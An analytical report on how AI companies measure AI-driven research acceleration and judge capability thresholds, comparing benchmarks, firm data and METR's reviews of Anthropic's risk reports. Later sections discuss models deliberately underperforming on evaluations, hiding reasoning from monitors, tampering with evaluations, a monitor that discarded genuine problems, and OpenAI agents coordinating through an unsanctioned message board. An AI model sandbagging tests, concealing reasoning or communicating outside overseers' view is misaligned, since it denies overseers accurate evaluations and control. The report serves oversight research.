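In the interviews, OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. This suggests that respondents value agents highly, although the trade was hypothetical.

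METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to an outside measurement of results. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

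*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached the 80% figure.

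Using this result to defend benchmarks is circular. Anthropic sells AI models, and METR used benchmarks to measure how much those models had improved. If the scores overstate how useful the models are, they also overstate how much the company's output has grown. The results of a bank or a hospital, such as sound loans or healthier patients, do not depend on an AI test.

Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% both describe research work but measure different things. Anthropic's figure is the share of work that Claude leads, weighted by human working time and based partly on Claude's own ratings. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. OpenAI's figure is the share of delegated tasks that agents finished. An organisation could have a high success rate while delegating very little, or let agents lead most of its work and have to discard much of the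 result.

### Productivity across firms

Most companies use agents less intensively than the companies that build them. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

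Administrative records don't depend on managers' impressions. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) combined Danish records of pay and hours with surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that seemed likely to benefit from chatbots. It found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours, though users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before capable agents. Output could also rise without changing pay or hours.

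Vendors report larger savings. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Revealed Who's Actually Winning at AI* describes an OpenAI survey of 9,000 workers, in which the average user at a business customer reported saving 40 to 60 minutes a day, or 8% to 13% of an eight-hour day. The respondents estimated the savings themselves, and their companies had already chosen to buy the product. The survey figure also does not measure what they did with the time.

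Differences between companies may be more informative than the averages. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that the most advanced business users have access to the same models as other customers but are deepening their use faster. They delegate whole tasks, give agents the necessary context and tools, and use them outside software development. A model's benchmark score is the same for every customer, so it cannot explain why one firm gets more out of the model than another. But these data describe use rather than results, and well-run firms may both adopt AI sooner and perform better for other reasons.

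Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reports that British and American employment statistics show little sign of AI, and that advertisements for software engineers have risen on the job site Indeed. This is evidence that AI is not rapidly replacing workers, but it is weak evidence about productivity, because a company whose programmers become more productive may hire more of them.

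### Why scores and records disagree

One explanation for the gap is that benchmarks overstate ability. Hong and colleagues suggest that this happens because benchmarks use easily graded tasks, models are trained for the tests, and developers design benchmarks to compare new models with old ones instead of with people. Epoch AI's trial is good evidence for this explanation because it largely rules out the others. The staff gave the models the tasks directly and judged each piece of work itself, so neither slow adoption nor a delay before the work affected the organisation's output could have lowered the scores.

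Slow adoption fits the survey of executives better. Those who used AI did so only briefly, and the average across all executives was 1.5 hours a week. It does not fit OpenAI, whose researchers use agents all day and still see them fail at most inference coding. The explanation may therefore differ between organisations, since an AI company regularly reaches the limits of what agents can do and an ordinary company may be far from them.

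Bottlenecks would reduce the benefit even if agents were reliable and everyone used them. Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's figures includes a simple case in which coding takes half of researchers' time and progress needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Output could then at most double, even if coding took no time. If a company's researchers produce much more than twice as much code as before, either the proportions are not fixed or some of the extra code is less valuable. In the discussion of the essay, one contributor describes a team that can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusions.

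Experts also disagree about how much faster researchers would have to work for AI progress to double. Anthropic observed a gain of about fourfold and estimated that doubling progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that fivefold would be enough. Under Amdahl's law, the first estimate implies that the accelerated work originally took up 51% of the time, and the second that it took up 63%. Neither side used this formula, but it shows how a small disagreement about the share of work that isn't accelerated can produce an eightfold difference in the estimated speedup required.

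Reviewing agents' output is one part of the remaining work that can grow. On 6 October, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after finding a sign error that undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. The quick corrections are encouraging, but an organisation whose agents produce many more results needs more people or better tools to check them.

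Poor measurement could hide real gains in early figures, as with office computers in the 1990s. GitHub's rewrite probably saved the company years of work, but official statistics would record the AI bill as a cost and show no new product. If the new program is cheaper to maintain, the benefit will appear gradually in later years, mixed with the effects of everything else the company does.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Epoch AI's results and the two rewrites fit this description well. If they are right about organisational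 change, better benchmark scores would change little in a company that had not changed who makes decisions, who checks the work and who is responsible for it.

The opposing case is that firm data reflect older technology. Becker, an expert quoted by Coast FM, points out that economic statistics describe conditions some months ago, while some of the most extraordinary progress happened in the past few months. The executives' survey covered three years, and for most of that time agents could do much less than they can now. METR's assessment is a more direct challenge, because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further over the next year.

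Anthropic is an unusual test of the argument about organisational change because its staff build the agents, know their weaknesses and can reorganise their work to use them. If ordinary firms with the same models saw similar gains within a year or two, the current figures would mostly reflect a delay. If the gains stayed concentrated in firms that had reorganised, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's explanation would be stronger. Testing this requires following the same firms over time and recording which models they use, what they delegate and what they produce.

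## How AI companies judge capability thresholds

AI companies must make some decisions before anyone can study firms over several years. The leading companies publish safety policies with capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model dangerous without stronger safeguards. One is the ability to automate AI research, because AI that improved its own successors might advance faster than companies and governments could respond. To decide whether a model has reached this threshold, a company must draw a conclusion about organisation-level capability, often from test scores.

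### What the thresholds describe

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, gives two conditions, either of which is enough. The first is that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

Anthropic's definition of the acceleration requires the company to observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

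Twice the rate of progress means two years of progress in one. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, the combined gain is ninefold, and at twice the rate it would be 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity, which is only an input to progress, might not double the rate. The February version of the policy did not specify which kind of doubling counted, and Anthropic (2026) clarified this in April.

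OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and for Critical it also requires safeguards during development. In the April 2025 version, a model is High if its effect, compared with 2024, equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and keeps up this pace for several months. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

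Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) also has two conditions. One is that AI could do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost. The other is that using AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate.

| Policy | Condition | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | AI does all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | One worker |
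| Anthropic, 2026 | AI can replace all research scientists and engineers | A whole research staff |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Progress doubles its pace | An organisation's rate of progress |
| OpenAI, High | Every researcher gains the equivalent of a skilled assistant | Help for each worker |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI is a superhuman research scientist | One worker |
| OpenAI, Critical | A new generation takes a fifth of the time | An organisation's rate of progress |
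| Google DeepMind | AI can replace any team that improves AI | A team |
| Google DeepMind | Progress is substantially faster than before | An organisation's rate of progress |

Conditions about one worker concern technical ability and member competence, conditions about a team or staff concern collective competence, and conditions about a rate of progress concern organisational effect. A company could meet one kind of condition without meeting the others. For example, thousands of mediocre agents might double a laboratory's progress even if none of them could replace a researcher. A superhuman research scientist might also add little at a laboratory that had run out of computing power.

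A company can test a model's ability before using the model widely, but it can only measure a change in its own progress afterwards. OpenAI's framework therefore treats the superhuman researcher as a leading indicator and the faster generations as a lagging one. But the leading indicator is hard to apply. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework has no criterion to distinguish a "superhuman research-scientist" from today's models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks.

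### A staff survey as evidence

Anthropic's 2024 policy set its threshold at the point where AI could automate an entry-level researcher or caused a dramatic acceleration, whichever came first. By February 2026, the company could no longer determine from tests alone whether a model had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers a report in which Anthropic's models had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most of its autonomy evaluations. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to establish and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

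Anthropic based part of its case on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) considered the results weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and people find it hard to judge such questions accurately. Anthropic's summary also counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low.

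METR agreed anyway, because its own evaluations and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research suggested that the model could not do so. Anthropic could not have relied on all of this evidence when deciding to release the model, because some of it appeared only afterwards.

### Conflicting measures in the August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covers the company's models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* describes how the company used a test called CoBench to judge whether AI could replace its researchers. In the test, a model has to find the root causes of problems that arose at Anthropic and that its staff solved.

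Model 2 found 62.8% of the causes, Claude Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%, so it concluded that none of the three could. The test has an advantage over public benchmarks because its problems come from Anthropic itself, but the 85% mark is hard to interpret. Somebody at Anthropic solved each of the problems, so the staff as a group would score 100%, while a single good researcher might score less than Model 2. Anthropic also removed problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, so the scores understate how many of the company's problems the models can diagnose. Finding causes is also only part of research, which includes choosing what to study.

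On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, however, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz suspects this is an underestimate, because Anthropic may have built Model 2 for internal work and not trained it in many general skills. If so, a general index could miss an advance in the work that the threshold concerns.

Some engineers at Anthropic also thought that AI might be able to replace junior employees within several months. Such answers would have suggested that a threshold was close under the 2024 wording, but they are much weaker evidence under the July wording, which requires AI to replace the whole research staff.

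The evidence on acceleration depends even more on the choice of measure. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products. Engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In informal October polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. All these figures could be accurate even if models were improving only twice as fast, because faster coding does not speed up the rest of research.

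Anthropic's public report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

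No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's later estimate for October was 1.9, but most of its team would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's models also improved relatively slowly for a time before late 2025, and using that period as the baseline could make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

The rule for attributing the acceleration to AI can also affect whether a company meets the threshold. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR tentatively estimated, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's policy does not require AI to account for the entire doubling, so 1.9 is the relevant figure. A stricter rule would put the company further from the threshold.

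METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The two judgements are compatible because Anthropic treats a doubling as an early warning. Anthropic most fears a scenario in which AI-driven research multiplies effective computing by between a thousand and ten billion within a year.

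### Who has to prove what

Anthropic considers its threshold met if it "determines" that one of the conditions holds. The company says in its policy that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will be decisive, so it ultimately has to judge conflicting evidence.

OpenAI followed a more cautious rule for cybersecurity in August. Based on test results and expert assessments, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, and it restricted work on the model without showing that the model had them. If Anthropic had applied the same rule to automated research, its private estimate would probably have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed. The two decisions therefore differ partly in where they place the burden of proof, and better benchmarks would not remove that difference.

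*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because a company's revenue depends on continuing development. It notes that outside groups had evaluated GPT-5.5's biology and cybersecurity abilities and checked whether it deliberately underperformed in tests, but nobody outside OpenAI had evaluated its capacity for self-improvement.

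METR's reviews of Anthropic are a step in this direction, although they have come to rely less on testing and more on information from the company. In June, METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5 mainly with its own tests. Three months later, METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 primarily from background trends and from material supplied by Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR's own tests were a small supplement. METR neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models during its autumn investigation. A company's internal records may be better evidence about its research than any outside test, but an evaluator that uses them depends on the company to supply them.

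### Why low capability carries the argument

Another part of Anthropic's report covers misalignment, the possibility that a model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by sabotaging safety research. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of this part in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards or alignment training.

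The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that METR's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

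Mowshowitz reports that one stage of that monitoring reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine problems. Anthropic also did not notice that models in one of its evaluations had unintended internet access until an incident at OpenAI prompted a review of old records.

Weak safeguards make it more important to measure capability correctly. Anthropic's report breaks risk down into the chance that misalignment occurs, the harm it would cause, and the share of that harm that nobody prevents. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and safeguards would stop half of its attempts to cause a catastrophe. If there is a 1% chance that such a model is capable of causing one, the overall risk is 0.05%. If the tests have missed an ability and the chance that it is capable is really 40%, the risk is 2%, even with the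 same motives and safeguards.

Anthropic's own argument has the same dependence. Anthropic first claims that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning that leaves no trace in what they write, and acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The evidence comes largely from evaluations, and a model that could hide its reasoning might also hide its ability in them.

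### What a low score can rule out

A low benchmark score shows that a model cannot automate research only if the tasks are necessary for the work, the model performed at its best on the test, and there is no other way to get the same result, including by using many more agents.

Whether the tasks are necessary depends on the threshold. A model that fails at one essential part of the job cannot replace a whole research staff. METR found that Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task and prioritised the wrong information. If it does this regularly, it cannot replace the people who now make those choices. But it could still help double the rate of progress, because people could make those choices and leave the rest of the work to it. Low scores are much better evidence against full replacement than against acceleration.

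Companies have not always measured the best their models can do. In a review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic admitted that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or choosing the best of several attempts. Models may also underperform deliberately. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI to read the model's reasoning and concluded that strategic underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the results were not misleading. Reading a model's reasoning becomes less reliable if models learn to recognise tests without mentioning it, and METR has since begun studying how well models could tamper with evaluations.

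The easiest premise to overlook is that a company can run agents in large numbers. An agent that solves a research problem on 2% of attempts looks nearly useless in a benchmark, but a company that makes 200 independent attempts has a 98% chance of at least one success. The company can use that success if it can identify it with little effort. Groups of agents can also find approaches that no single-agent test includes, as OpenAI's agents did when they coordinated through an unsanctioned message board.

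### What a high score can establish

A high score would show that a model can automate research only if any model able to do the tasks could also do the rest of the work. No current suite comes close to meeting this condition. Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, but it occasionally misread detailed instructions and made the poor research choices described above. Scoring flaws and training on test questions make a high score even weaker evidence that a model can automate research.

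If a model scores high on a test, the company can no longer use that test to rule out the ability. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model can automate research. Suppose also that a model with this ability would pass a test suite 95% of the time, and a model without it 5% of the time. The probability that the new model has the ability drops to about 0.6% if it fails and rises to about 68% if it passes.

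Now suppose the suite has become saturated, so that models without the ability also pass 95% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the model has the ability is still 10%, because both kinds of model were equally likely to pass. It would be equally wrong for the company to treat the result as reassuring or as proof of danger.

METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. Past trends can help predict what the next ordinary model will be able to do, but they are poor evidence about whether AI has begun to speed up AI research, because a speed-up would break the trend.

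### Acting on an early warning

A company can have good reason to add safeguards even when a benchmark proves very little. Suppose unnecessary safeguards would cause a loss of 1 unit, missing safeguards would cause a loss of 50, and the safeguards would prevent that whole loss. The company should then act whenever the probability of danger is above 2%, so a test result justifies safeguards if it leaves the probability above that level. In the saturated suite example, the remaining 10% would be enough.

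Direct evidence also takes time to gather. A company needs several models to establish that its rate of progress has doubled, and at that rate a six-month wait allows a year's worth of normal progress. Some of the measures that Anthropic plans to complete by the time it reaches its threshold would take more than a week, including research into protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers and a central log of all critical AI development.

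An early-warning test should therefore be easier than the threshold. A model that cannot diagnose faults in ordinary experiments is unlikely to replace a research staff. If it can, the company needs harder tests and better safeguards. Anthropic's policy mentions the possibility of adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds that would trigger milder measures. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra suggest that a company can act early without greatly disrupting its research, since researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other projects.

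The main objection is that easy tests produce false alarms, and a company may respond by changing the rule. Mowshowitz expects any leading laboratory to change or work around its threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless. He accepts that evidence can justify a more lenient rule, but wants a much higher bar for changes, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold.

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for automated research several times since 2024. Some of the changes made it clearer, but changing the comparison from an entry-level researcher to the entire research staff also made that condition much harder to meet. An outside body with the power to decide when a model has crossed a threshold could prevent a company from moving the threshold when convenient. That body would need access to internal data as well as test scores, and the freedom to publish enough of the data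 for others to check its decision. Anthropic justified its redactions to METR's November assessment by saying the details could help other developers accelerate.
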